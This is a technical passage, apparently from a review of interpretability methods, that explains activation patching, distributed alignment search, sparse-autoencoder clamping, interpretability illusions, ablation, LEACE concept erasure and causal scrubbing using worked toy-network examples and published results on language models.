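They also tested 129 small transformers compiled from programs, a type of model that researchers use as benchmarks. In 99 of them, INT was practically zero everywhere, so a method that does well on these benchmarks may never have been tested on the problem.

### Patching several components together

Individual scores also can't be added up to get the joint effect. In the product example, patching h1 lowers the output by 2 and patching h2 lowers it by 12, but patching both lowers it by 11 rather than 14. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this difference of −3 a cross-interaction. With more components, there is one such term for every pair and every larger group, so the number of terms grows exponentially.

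In GPT-2 small, patching the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit helped the model a little while the circuit was intact, since patching them alone lowered the difference by 1.44. Once the circuit was patched, they pushed the model toward the wrong name, and patching them too raised the difference by 1.08.

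Cross-interactions can also correct a mistaken reading of INT. Patching the Name Movers makes almost no difference to the effect of three of the four backup heads that resemble them, even though all four have negative INT, which might suggest that they take over when the Name Movers fail. Another backup head, with an INT of only −0.07, does take over, and its NIE rises from 0.05 to 0.31. An interaction with the rest of the network doesn't show which other component is responsible, and testing every combination takes too much compute in a large model.

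### States that single patches never reach

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether patching a head would still change the logit difference by, say, 0.5 after another head upstream had changed. They argue that patching one component at a time generally can't answer this, because it never produces the internal states that would show whether the effect changes.

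For example, in the branch with m and z, h1 is 4 and m is 8 on the base input. Imagine a second network whose output z has the extra term (h1 − 4) × (m − 2 × h1). Patching h1 recomputes m as 2 × h1, so the second factor is 0. Patching m leaves h1 at 4, so the first factor is 0. No single patch of h1 or m on this base input therefore distinguishes the two networks. Setting h1 to 3 while holding m at 8 does, because z is then 14 in the original network and 12 in the second. Patching m on a base input where h1 isn't 4 would also expose this term, but for any finite list of base inputs, single patches could miss a more complicated term.

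Kadu and colleagues calculate how much can go undetected when the connections are linear plus a constant. A cubic polynomial in two activations has 10 coefficients, and single patches from one base input fix only 7 combinations of them, leaving 30% of the degrees of freedom undetermined. With five activations, 71.4% remain undetermined. But only terms of degree 5 or higher can go undetected through the normalization steps they analyze, and no polynomial term can through a softmax, the function attention uses to turn scores into weights.

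Real networks don't follow these idealized lines exactly. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, single patches could in principle distinguish all the cubic hypotheses, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the interaction predicted from the connection would have been more than ten times as visible, in mean square, if the researchers had patched both activations together. These results show what the experiments could have detected, but don't establish whether the models contained such an interaction.

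To answer it, Kadu and colleagues propose running the missing combinations. For an upstream head A and a later head B, they calculate

T = Y(both changed) − Y(A changed, B held) − Y(B changed, A held) + Y(neither changed)

where "held" means fixed at the base value. If T is zero, B's measured effect carries over to the changed state of A. This requires two extra runs for each state tested.

Kadu and colleagues applied the test to the Name Movers and the S-Inhibition heads, which make the Name Movers attend less to the repeated name. In the median run, the root mean square of T over the tested states was only 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. T was larger in some states, with a median worst case of 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small T in all eight sentence templates. The planned comparison with heads that have no known role in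 the task was inconclusive because most of their values were too close to the numerical noise. Kadu and colleagues therefore still call the result exploratory.

A small T is compatible with the large INT that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for a Name Mover, because INT compares contexts in which everything around the head changes, while for T only one upstream head changes. Kadu and colleagues also force the Name Mover's output, so their test can't detect S-Inhibition's main role in the published circuit, which is to change what the Name Mover writes.

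Fitting a formula to single patches could not replace the extra runs. A cubic model fitted to the single patches predicted T with a median error of 7.45 logits, whereas guessing zero gave an error of 0.010. Kadu and colleagues recommend recording the internal states that an experiment reaches, and comparing methods only over the same range of patched values. In their own data, 105 of the 185 runs at first seemed to contain an interaction that joint patching constrained less well than single patching, but only 9 did after they matched the ranges.

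### Which problems come from the intervention being hard

The interaction within the indirect effect doesn't depend on the type of intervention. In the product example, if we subtract 1 from h1 instead of patching it, the output still falls by 2 on the base input and rises by 1 on the source input, because the product makes the effect of h1 depend on h2.

Changing the type of intervention wouldn't solve the problem of unreached states either. On any single input, an intervention on h1 alone has the same effect as some hard intervention on h1, so m still equals 2 × h1. Reaching other combinations requires changing both activations, either by patching them or by adding to them.

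Masking, by contrast, does come from replacing the mechanism. On the branch with output z, patching h1 to 3 lowers z by 4, and patching m to its source value of 6 lowers z by 2. Patching both lowers z by only 4, because the patched m no longer responds to h1, and patching h1 alone already brings m to 6. The cross-interaction is therefore −2, even though the network has no nonlinear steps. If a researcher instead subtracts 1 from h1 and 2 from m, z again falls by 4 and 2 separately, but it falls by 6 when both changes are made together.

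In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative cross-interactions in all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head and one of the nine heads that help detect the repeated name. They interpret this as evidence that the S-Inhibition heads depend on information from the other heads. Masking alone would also make the interactions negative, so the result supports that dependence but doesn't show that the two heads' outputs combine nonlinearly. The contrast T avoids this ambiguity by holding the later component fixed when only the earlier one changes. For h1 and m, T = 12 − 14 − 14 + 16 = 0.

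## Patching directions and learned features

In trained networks, one feature is often spread over many neurons, each of which also helps represent other features. Patching a single neuron then changes part of that feature and disturbs several others. To change one feature alone, a researcher has to change several neurons together, by amounts that leave the other features unchanged.

### A quantity spread over two neurons

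The example network already has this problem. Neither h1 = x1 + x2 nor h2 = x1 − x2 carries x1 alone, but two combinations of them recover the inputs:

- u = (h1 + h2) / 2, which equals x1
- w = (h1 − h2) / 2, which equals x2

On the base input, (3, 1), u is 3 and w is 1. On the source input, (1, 2), u is 1 and w is 2. Because h1 = u + w and h2 = u − w, giving u its source value while keeping w at its base value requires setting h1 to 2 and h2 to 0. No choice of whole neurons to patch produces these values.

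| Change on the base input | h1 | h2 | u | w | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Patch h1 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Patch h2 | 4 | −1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Patch both | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Set u to 1, keep w | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Patching h2 happens to give the same output here as setting u, but it changes both u and w. On the base input (0, 1), patching h2 leaves y at −1, while setting u to 1 changes y to 2.

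If F1 and F2 are the old mechanisms of h1 and h2, setting u to 1 replaces them with

- new h1 = 1 + (F1 − F2) / 2
- new h2 = 1 − (F1 − F2) / 2

Each new mechanism uses both old ones, so this is an interventional on h1 and h2. In terms of u and w, the same change is a hard intervention on u, because it replaces u's mechanism, which was x1, with the constant 1 and leaves w's mechanism unchanged.

Geiger and colleagues introduced interventionals for this situation. The equivalent soft intervention on this network is h1 := 1 + x2 and h2 := 1 − x2, but for a feature spread over thousands of neurons, writing out the soft intervention would require copying everything those neurons compute apart from that feature.

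To define the intervention, researchers have to define u and say what stays fixed. If they hold h2 at 2 instead of holding w at 1, setting u to 1 makes h1 equal to 0 and y equal to 4. Researchers usually hold fixed everything at right angles to the direction they change, which here means holding w fixed.

### Change coordinates, intervene, change back

The general construction starts with a change of coordinates τ, a one-to-one map from total settings of the old variables to total settings of new ones. Geiger and colleagues' Definition 28 uses it to translate a whole model M into a model τ(M). If F computes all the old mechanisms at once, the mechanism of a new variable X* is

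F_X*(v*) = the X* part of τ(F(τ⁻¹(v*)))

We convert the new values to old ones, apply the old mechanisms, and convert the result back. For the example network, this gives u = x1, w = x2 and y = 3 × u − w.

Now take any hard intervention i* on the new variables. The matching interventional on the original model is

I⟨F⟩(v) = τ⁻¹(τ(F(v)), with the targeted values replaced by those in i*)

Theorem 30 states that the two interventions agree:

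τ(solutions of M after I) = solutions of τ(M) after i*

If v is a solution of the modified original model, then v equals I⟨F⟩(v). Applying τ to both sides cancels the τ⁻¹. In τ(v), the targeted variables therefore have the values in i* and all the others satisfy their translated mechanisms, so τ(v) is a solution of the modified new model. Applying τ⁻¹ to a solution of the new model proves the other direction. The proof does not require a unique solution, so it also covers cyclic models.

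Interventionals built this way form an intervention algebra. Setting one decimal digit of a number, discussed earlier, is another example, where τ converts the number into its digits.

Geiger and colleagues' definition allows τ to mix variables from different layers, but this can create cycles. If we replaced h1 and y with their sum and difference, each new variable would depend on the other. Experimenters usually avoid this by changing coordinates within one layer.

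The theorem holds for every one-to-one map. Rotating the axes of u and w by ten degrees would give new variables that also mix x1 and x2, and setting them would still be a hard intervention in the new model. So the theorem guarantees only that the translation is consistent, not that the network uses the new variables.

### Patching in the new coordinates

Patching works in the new coordinates too. Geiger and colleagues call it a distributed interchange intervention, and for u it takes four steps:

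1. Run the source input, compute u from h1 and h2, and store its value, 1.
2. Run the base input as far as h1 and h2, and convert them to u = 3 and w = 1.
3. Replace u with 1 and convert back, which gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 0.
4. Let the run continue to the output, 2.

A patch can take different coordinates from different source inputs. If u comes from (1, 2) and w from (0, 5), then h1 is 6, h2 is −4 and y is −2. The patch fixes both neurons at these values regardless of the base input, so it is also a hard intervention on the neurons.

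*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* calls the operation soft, in Eberhardt and Scheines's sense, because the patched neurons still depend on their parents. In the terminology used here, a patch that keeps some coordinates from the base run is an interventional on the neurons. On the features, the same patch is a hard intervention if the whole dataset shares one source, and a soft intervention if each base input has its own source.

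### Learning the rotation

We could find u and w in the example network by looking at the weights. For larger networks, *Finding Alignments* introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the coordinates from a hypothesis about what the network computes, stated as a small algorithm with named variables.

The two-neuron network mentioned earlier shows why a rotation of the hidden values has to be learned. The network computes whether both inputs are true, and its hidden values on (0, 1) are −0.34 and 0.94. The proposed algorithm copies the inputs into two variables and then checks that both are true. If we run the algorithm on (0, 1) but set its first variable to the value it has on (1, 1), the answer is "true". Patching the network's first neuron in the same way changes its value to 0.60 and the output to −0.26, which counts as "false". The results differ because the weights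 rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both. If we undo the rotation, patch the first coordinate and rotate back, the hidden values become 0.60 and 1.28 and the output is 0.08, which counts as "true", matching the algorithm's answer.

DAS looks for such a rotation by gradient descent, which adjusts numbers in small steps to reduce an error, called the loss. The loss is a sum over combinations of base inputs b and source inputs s:

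Σ Loss(network's output on b with the rotated coordinates patched from s, algorithm's output on b with the variable patched from s)

The experiments use cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives a high probability to the algorithm's answer. The search changes only the rotation, not the network's weights. The researcher still chooses the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable of the algorithm. The experiments score the result by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

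The main test used the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the first layer of a small trained network, DAS found coordinates for the two intermediate variables with an IIA of 1.00. A search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 0.60, and the whole-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to learn the rotation, so they are somewhat optimistic.

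However, DAS didn't make every hypothesis fit. For an algorithm that only stores the identity of the first object, IIA never rose above 0.55, when guessing would give about 0.5. With random weights, DAS couldn't raise IIA at all on small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a large random layer offers many more directions to search.

A perfect score also doesn't prove that a network represents the relation in the matched algorithm. In a version of BERT trained to classify whether one sentence implies another, DAS found a perfect match for an algorithm that records whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". But a second rotation split the coordinates for this relation into two parts, one for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98, so the network had stored the two words rather than the relation between them. In the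 equality network, the same check for the first object's identity within the "first pair matches" coordinates scored only 0.51, so that network did seem to represent the relation itself.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to the language model Alpaca with Boundless DAS, which also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. It makes this number learnable by giving each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 and mixing base and source values in proportion. With a weight of 0.5, patching u from 3 toward 1 gives 2, and patching again gives 1.5. The second patch doesn't overwrite the first, so a partial weight makes the operation an interventional even on the features. Weights of exactly 0 or 1 restore ordinary distributed patching.

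### Features from a sparse autoencoder

DAS requires researchers to specify an algorithm to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns features from activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a list of feature values, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each value by that feature's fixed direction and adds up the results to reconstruct the vector. Training reduces the reconstruction error while penalizing the use of many features at once.

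If the decoder exactly undid the encoder, and every list of feature values came from one activation vector, this would be a change of coordinates and Theorem 30 would apply. In practice the reconstruction is approximate. The list is also usually much longer than the vector, so many lists decode to the same vector and the encoder can return only one of them.

A small autoencoder for the example network has features f1 = 0.8 × u and f2 = 0.8 × w, with negative values replaced by zero. Its decoder returns h1 = f1 + f2 and h2 = f1 − f2. On the base input, f1 is 2.4 and f2 is 0.8, so the reconstruction is (3.2, 1.6) instead of (4, 2), and the error is (0.8, 0.4).

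Clamping a feature means fixing it at a chosen value. A researcher can then pass on only the decoder's output, which drops the reconstruction error, or add the error back.

| Change on the base input | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Use the reconstruction, no clamping | 3.2 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Clamp f1 to 1, lose the error | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Clamp f1 to 1, add the error back | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
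| Clamp f1 to 1 twice, adding the error back each time | 2.32 | 0.32 | 2.96 |

Without the error, the output y falls to 6.4 before the feature is clamped, so part of the change in y has nothing to do with the clamp. Adding the error back removes that part, and the new activation is the old one plus (1 − f1) times the feature's direction, where the encoder computes f1 from the old activation.

Both versions use the old activations, so clamping is a functional intervention on the neurons, but it doesn't behave like a hard intervention on a feature. After the first clamp, u is 1.6 and the encoder returns 1.28 for f1 instead of 1, so a second clamp to the same value changes the activations again. The better the encoder and decoder undo each other along the clamped direction, the smaller this discrepancy.

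Clamping is an exact hard intervention on a different model, which includes the autoencoder. In that model, f1, f2 and the error are extra variables, and later layers read the sum of the decoder's output and the error. Without clamping, this model gives the original outputs. Setting f1 to 1 twice is now the same as setting it once. But the model combines the clamped value with an error computed from the unclamped activation, and this combination may never occur on a real input.

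### When the map does the work

Theorem 30 does not require the change of coordinates to be a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the change can be any one-to-one function within each layer, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm perfectly.

Two of the assumptions suggest why. The first is that different inputs produce different hidden activations, so a flexible enough function can recover the input from the activations and calculate any intermediate variable in the algorithm. The second is that the later layers can produce every possible output. For each patch, some activation vector therefore leads to the algorithm's answer, and the map back to the neurons can return that vector. This means the map can work like a lookup table, with the network contributing little beyond distinct activations.

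Sutter and colleagues repeated the original DAS experiments with more powerful maps. On the hierarchical equality task, the first layer no longer stood out as the easiest to match, and IIA exceeded 80% even on networks with random weights. They also tested indirect object identification on the Pythia language models. Their maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialized models and aligned the task's algorithm with the smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

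One answer is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does with its rotations. Rotations failed on small random networks and on the wrong algorithm for hierarchical equality, which shows that they can't match everything. But the restriction rests on the assumption that networks store features as directions, and there is evidence that they store some features nonlinearly, which a linear search would miss. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

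In their Pythia results, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed. A high IIA is therefore more informative when researchers report how complex a map it required and whether the same kind of map does as well on a network with random weights.

### Activating a dormant path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that patching even a linear direction can give the right outputs for the wrong reason. They were concerned that the direction can combine one part that varies with the feature but has no effect on the output and another that could affect the output but never varies on normal inputs.

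We can build such a case by adding two activations to the example network:

- n = x1, which no later part of the network uses
- d = 0 on every input, although the output now includes 6 × d

On ordinary inputs, y is the same as before. Let t = (n + d) / 2. We patch t from the source input into the base input, holding (n − d) / 2 fixed. On the base input, n is 3 and d is 0, so t is 1.5, while on the source input t is 0.5. The patch makes n equal to 2 and d equal to −1, which lowers y from 8 to 2.

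Patching u gives exactly the same output. The weight of 6 makes the two outputs agree for every base and source, so a search that looked only at outputs would give t a perfect score as the place where the network stores x1. Yet patching t leaves h1 and h2, which normally carry x1 to the output, unchanged. The patch changes the output through d, which is always zero in normal use.

Patching n and d together to their source values, 1 and 0, leaves y at 8. If t really carried x1 to the output, patching the whole space that contains t should have changed y too.

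Makelov and colleagues reported the effect in a mathematical example and in language models performing indirect object identification and factual recall. Wu and colleagues, who had developed Boundless DAS, replied in 2024 that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

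The example network gives some reason for caution about the definition. Raising h1 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves y unchanged, and the direction of u contains some of this change, since (1, 1) is 0.6 × (1, 2) plus 0.2 × (2, −1). A test that rejected every direction with a part that doesn't affect the output would reject u, even though u correctly describes how the network stores x1. The stronger warning sign is a part that affects the output only because the patch has moved it outside its normal range. The reply doesn't remove that risk, because t gets a perfect score on any test that measures only outputs.

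### Leaving the natural range

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats the dormant path as one case of a wider problem: interventions often produce activations that no input would. Suppose the example network only ever receives whole numbers. Patching h1 on the base input gives h1 = 3 and h2 = 2, which would require the inputs 2.5 and 0.5. Patching u gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, the normal activations for the input (1, 1).

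Patching can produce unnatural activations even with good coordinates. Grant and colleagues consider natural activations that fill a circle of radius r centered at the origin. If the source is (r, 0) and the base is (0, r), patching the first coordinate gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 × r from its center. They prove that the only convex shape that patching never leaves is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. If two features are correlated, their natural range isn't such a box, and some patches will combine values that never occur together.

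They then measured the effect in language models for three methods:

- adding the difference between two average activations, in Llama 3 8B
- replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, in layer 25 of the same model
- patching with Boundless DAS, in the setting of *Interpretability at Scale*

The measure was earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance the points of one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, intervened activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. The autoencoder test involved no clamping, so imperfect reconstruction alone was enough to cause a difference.

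Such a difference doesn't always matter. In the network with n and d, patching u to 1 leaves n at 3, a combination no input produces, but this is harmless for claims about the output because nothing uses n. Grant and colleagues generalize this to changes that later computation ignores. If W is the next layer's weight matrix and W × v = 0, adding v to the activations has no effect on that layer's output. Such a change can still mislead a researcher who studies individual connections. For example, adding (2, −1) to h1 and h2 raises the contribution of h1 to y by 2 and lowers that of h2 by 2.

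Grant and colleagues' harmful example is a small circuit with four activations feeding three units, each of which outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative. A positive total across the units means class A. Natural inputs from class A give totals of 0.25 or 0.5, and those from class B give 0. Adding the average difference between the classes to the class-B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives a total of 0.5, the same as some natural class-A inputs. But all of it comes from the third unit, which is zero on every natural input. When Grant and colleagues moved the changed activations back into the natural range of class A, the third unit stayed at zero and the intervention no longer changed the answer.

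An extension of this circuit adds a third possible answer, class C, and a context value that pushes toward it. The same intervention gives class A when the context value is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. On natural activations, the circuit can output class C only when the value is at least 1. An experimenter who tested only context values below 0.75 would miss this discrepancy.

Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim. In their slides, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding "a" pathway that does something from finding "the" pathway. In the example with n and d, patching t shows that the network contains a path through d that can change the output, but not that the network normally uses that path.

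As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the DAS loss. For each patch, they average natural activations that have the variable values the patch is meant to produce, and penalize the patched activations' distance from this average. In the network with n and d, the natural activations for x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 are h1 = 2, h2 = 0, n = 1 and d = 0. Patching u leaves the activations 2 away from that point, because n is still 3, while patching t leaves them about 3.2 away. The penalty therefore favors u, although the two patches give identical outputs.

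On the Boundless DAS task, small weights on the new term reduced the distance from natural activations without lowering IIA. Most intervened examples had no natural counterpart in the original dataset, so Grant and colleagues had to generate suitable inputs.

They also trained a classifier on artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions and 16 noise dimensions. Here they compared the usual DAS loss with a version of the new term, used alone and applied only to the dimensions that DAS identifies as meaningful.

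| Training loss | Earth mover's distance | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Usual DAS loss | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| New term alone | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

The two have almost the same IIA, but the new term also did better when the learned coordinates were tested on classes with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variance in IIA on the new classes. This is good evidence that the distance matters in this artificial setting, where the meaningful dimensions are known. However, the penalty does not distinguish harmless departures from harmful ones, and a patch can still activate a hidden path while staying close to natural activations.

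## Ablation and concept erasure

Researchers ablate part of a network to remove the information it carries and see what stops working. The idea comes from neuroscience, where an injury that destroys a brain region and impairs an ability is evidence that the region helps produce that ability. But a network can't skip a number in the middle of a calculation, so researchers have to replace the old activation with something. They have used zeros, averages, values from random inputs and added noise, among other things. These methods are all called ablation, but they are different types of intervention.

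### Constants, random draws and noise

Zero ablation sets an activation to 0. Doing this to h1 on the base input, (3, 1), lowers the example network's output from 8 to 0 + 2 × 2 = 4. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over some set of inputs. Over the base and source inputs, h1 averages 3.5, which gives y = 7.5. Both are hard interventions, since the average is a fixed number once calculated.

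Resample ablation replaces an activation with its value on a randomly chosen input. If the base and source inputs are equally likely to be chosen, h1 is 4 or 3 and y is 8 or 7. Each draw is a hard intervention, and the whole procedure is a stochastic intervention.

Mean and resample ablation give the same average output here only because y is a weighted sum. Suppose a later unit computes (h1 − 3) × (h1 − 4), which is 0 on both inputs. Resampling h1 leaves this unit at 0, but mean ablation changes it to −0.25 and zero ablation changes it to 12. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues for resampling on similar grounds. A researcher who calls an activation unimportant usually means that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would work with any number in its place. Resampling keeps the activation's usual range of values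 and removes only its dependence on the current input.

Adding noise to a variable keeps its old value in the sum. If a researcher flips a coin to decide whether to add 1 to h1 or subtract 1, h1 becomes 5 or 3 on the base input and y becomes 9 or 7. This is a random shift, so it is an interventional. A second round of noise adds to the first instead of overwriting it.

Causal tracing, a method for finding where a language model stores facts, combines noise with patching. It corrupts activations with random noise, then restores the clean values one location at a time to see which restorations bring back the right answer. Each restoration is a patch from the clean run. Redwood Research points out that noise may have no effect on an activation much larger than the noise. If h1 were 4,000, adding or subtracting 1 would hide almost nothing.

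### Removing one direction

Concept erasure is meant to remove one concept from a vector of activations and leave everything else unchanged. The simplest way is to project out a direction. In the example network, u = (h1 + h2) / 2 carries x1 and w = (h1 − h2) / 2 carries x2. On the base input, projecting out the direction of u subtracts 3 from both h1 and h2, leaving h1 = 1, h2 = −1 and y = −1.

The projection sets u to 0 and leaves w at 1, so it is a hard intervention on u and an interventional on the neurons, like setting u to 1 in the earlier example. Projecting twice has the same result as projecting once.

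Geiger and colleagues describe zeroing, averaging and projecting as interventionals. Zeroing and averaging are also hard interventions, which are a special case of interventionals. "Interventional" is the one term that covers every ablation, including random draws and noise if the random number counts as an input to the network.

### LEACE

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which direction carries a concept. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that uses labeled examples to find what to remove. Four inputs to the example network illustrate this. In group A, x1 is 2 more than x2, and in group B they are equal.

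| Input | Group | h1 and h2 | h2 fixed at its mean | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | A | 4, 2 | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| (5, 3) | A | 8, 2 | 8, 1 | 7, 1 |
| (1, 1) | B | 2, 0 | 2, 1 | 3, 1 |
| (3, 3) | B | 6, 0 | 6, 1 | 7, 1 |

The value of h2 reveals the group. Fixing h2 at its mean removes that information from h2, but h1 still averages 6 in group A and 4 in group B, and a classifier could use that difference. LEACE removes the group information from both variables by replacing h1 with h1 − (h2 − 1) and h2 with h2 − (h2 − 1), which is always 1. On the base input, y is then 3 + 2 × 1 = 5.

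The general formula for a vector of activations x is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[x])

Here E[x] is the average activation vector. W rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, P projects onto the directions that covary with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula therefore subtracts the part of x that covaries with the concept.

LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the new activations with a lower average loss than a constant guess. This holds for every convex loss, including cross-entropy, which researchers usually use to train classifiers. *LEACE* proves that the guarantee is equivalent to every class having the same average activation vector. In the table, both groups average (5, 1) after LEACE.

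Among the affine maps that equalize the group averages, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the activations. In the example, it moves every vector by a squared distance of 2. Fixing u at its average of 3 and leaving w unchanged would also equalize the group averages, but with an average squared change of 4.

LEACE is still a projection, because applying it a second time changes nothing. It is oblique, so it doesn't have to move the activations along the direction it measures. In the example, it measures h2 but changes h1 and h2 by the same amount. This leaves h1 − h2 unchanged and fixes h2 at 1. LEACE is therefore a hard intervention if we describe the layer by the coordinates h1 − h2 and h2, but an interventional on the neurons.

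The guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear classifiers, and the later layers of a network are nonlinear. Suppose an activation in one group is 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise, while in the other group it is always 0. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but a classifier that checks whether the activation is 0 can tell the groups apart every time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that even linear scores can still carry information about ranking when the averages are equal. In this example, a random member of the first group scores higher than a random member of the second three times out of four.

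Two groups with the same overall average can also have different averages within subgroups. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and measured the gap between men and women in how well a classifier recognized each profession. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose back to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased representations.

### Erasing a concept from every layer

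Erasing a concept from one layer may not be enough if later layers can reconstruct it. The same work therefore applied LEACE to every layer of several language models, a procedure called concept scrubbing. Concept scrubbing fits the LEACE formula one layer at a time, because erasing the concept from one layer changes the activations in the next. The experiments erased part of speech, such as noun or verb, and measured each model's error in bits per byte of text.

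| | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Erasing random directions | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| SAL, an earlier erasure method | 3.24 | 4.69 |
| Guessing from token frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.66 |

The random control removed as many directions and barely raised the error, so these models do seem to depend on part-of-speech information. The strength of that dependence is harder to estimate, because using SAL alone would have made it look much larger, and even LEACE left Pythia 12B with a higher error than a model that uses no context. Removing part-of-speech information shouldn't raise the error more than removing all context, so later layers were probably also badly processing activations they don't normally receive.

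Erasing part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time harmed performance most at layer 11, although linear probes predict part of speech best from earlier layers. High probe accuracy at a layer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that erasing the information there will have the largest effect.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a complete hypothesis about how a network produces some behavior. The hypothesis specifies the important parts of the network and the feature that each one represents. If it is right, the network should still produce the behavior when each important part takes its value from any input on which its feature is the same, and each unimportant part takes its value from any input.

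Suppose the example network classifies an input as group A when y is above 7. The four inputs in the LEACE table give outputs of 8, 12, 2 and 6, so the network is right every time. One hypothesis is that h2 represents the group and h1 doesn't matter. Scrubbing (3, 1) then keeps h2 at 2, because h2 is the same throughout group A, and draws h1 at random from 2, 4, 6 and 8. The output is 6, 8, 10 or 12, so the classification is right three times out of four, as it is for the other inputs. If we count the original accuracy as 100% and guessing as 0%, the hypothesis recovers 50% of the performance.

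We could revise the hypothesis to say that h1 represents the group too. The value swapped in for h1 must now come from an input in the same group as the base input, so every answer is right and the score is 100%. But h1 is the sum of the inputs, which only happens to be higher on average in group A. Causal scrubbing checks whether the permitted swaps preserve the behavior, so it can accept a description that is only partly right. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

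In a deeper network, the method works backward from the output. For each important part, it draws an input on which the feature has the right value, then repeats the process for the parts that feed into it. One run can combine values from dozens of inputs. Once drawn, every value is a constant, so each run is a hard intervention. Across the dataset, the draws depend on the features of the base input, which makes the whole procedure stochastic.

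Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Its hypotheses recovered between 72% and 88% of the performance, and the most detailed one scored lowest. It also tested the standard account of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. In a two-layer model, this account recovered 35% of the performance. A revised account, in which the heads could match three consecutive tokens, along with other changes, recovered 86%.

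These percentages are a rescaled loss, where 100% is the original model's loss and, in the parenthesis task, 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. A score of 86% doesn't mean that researchers understand 86% of the mechanism. The essay *interpretability science* similarly argues that the number helps to compare hypotheses but isn't very meaningful as a fraction.

A wrong hypothesis can also score too well if it leaves out a circuit that normally suppresses the behavior, because scrubbing disables that circuit and performance goes up. One of the method's developers later said they were "pretty confused" about how to interpret the scores. The method's negative results also led the team to stop working on interpretability a few months later.

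### Choosing the constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing an activation with the constant that minimizes the ablated model's average loss, rather than with zero or the mean. In the table, the output is h1 × h2 and the loss is the squared difference from the original output.

| New h1 | Base output (normally 8) | Source output (normally −3) | Average squared error |
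|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 36.5 |
| 3.5, the mean | 7 | −3.5 | 0.625 |
| 4 or 3 at random | 8 or 6 | −4 or −3 | 1.25 |
| 3.8, the optimum | 7.6 | −3.8 | 0.4 |

The optimum is closer to the base value of 4 than to the source value of 3, because the base input has the larger h2, so an error in h1 raises the loss more there. By definition, no other constant gives a lower average loss, and neither does resampling, because its average loss is an average over the losses of different constants. Optimal ablation therefore measures the damage that remains when h1 is fixed at the best constant and carries no information about the current input. Li and Janson report that circuit searches using optimal ablation find smaller circuits with lower loss than searches using earlier ablation methods.

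Even a well-chosen constant can do damage that has little to do with what the component computed. On the base input, mean ablation of both hidden activations changes (4, 2) to (3.5, 0.5), a change of −0.5 in h1 and −1.5 in h2, which lowers y by 3.5. If we swap the two changes, so that h1 falls by 1.5 and h2 by 0.5, the total change is just as large but no longer matches the content of the activations, and y still falls by 2.5.

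*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) applies this kind of control to image classifiers. It compares the mean ablation of each block with the same change after its components are shuffled. In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled changes lowered it by practically the same amount. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones, so the test can detect when content matters.

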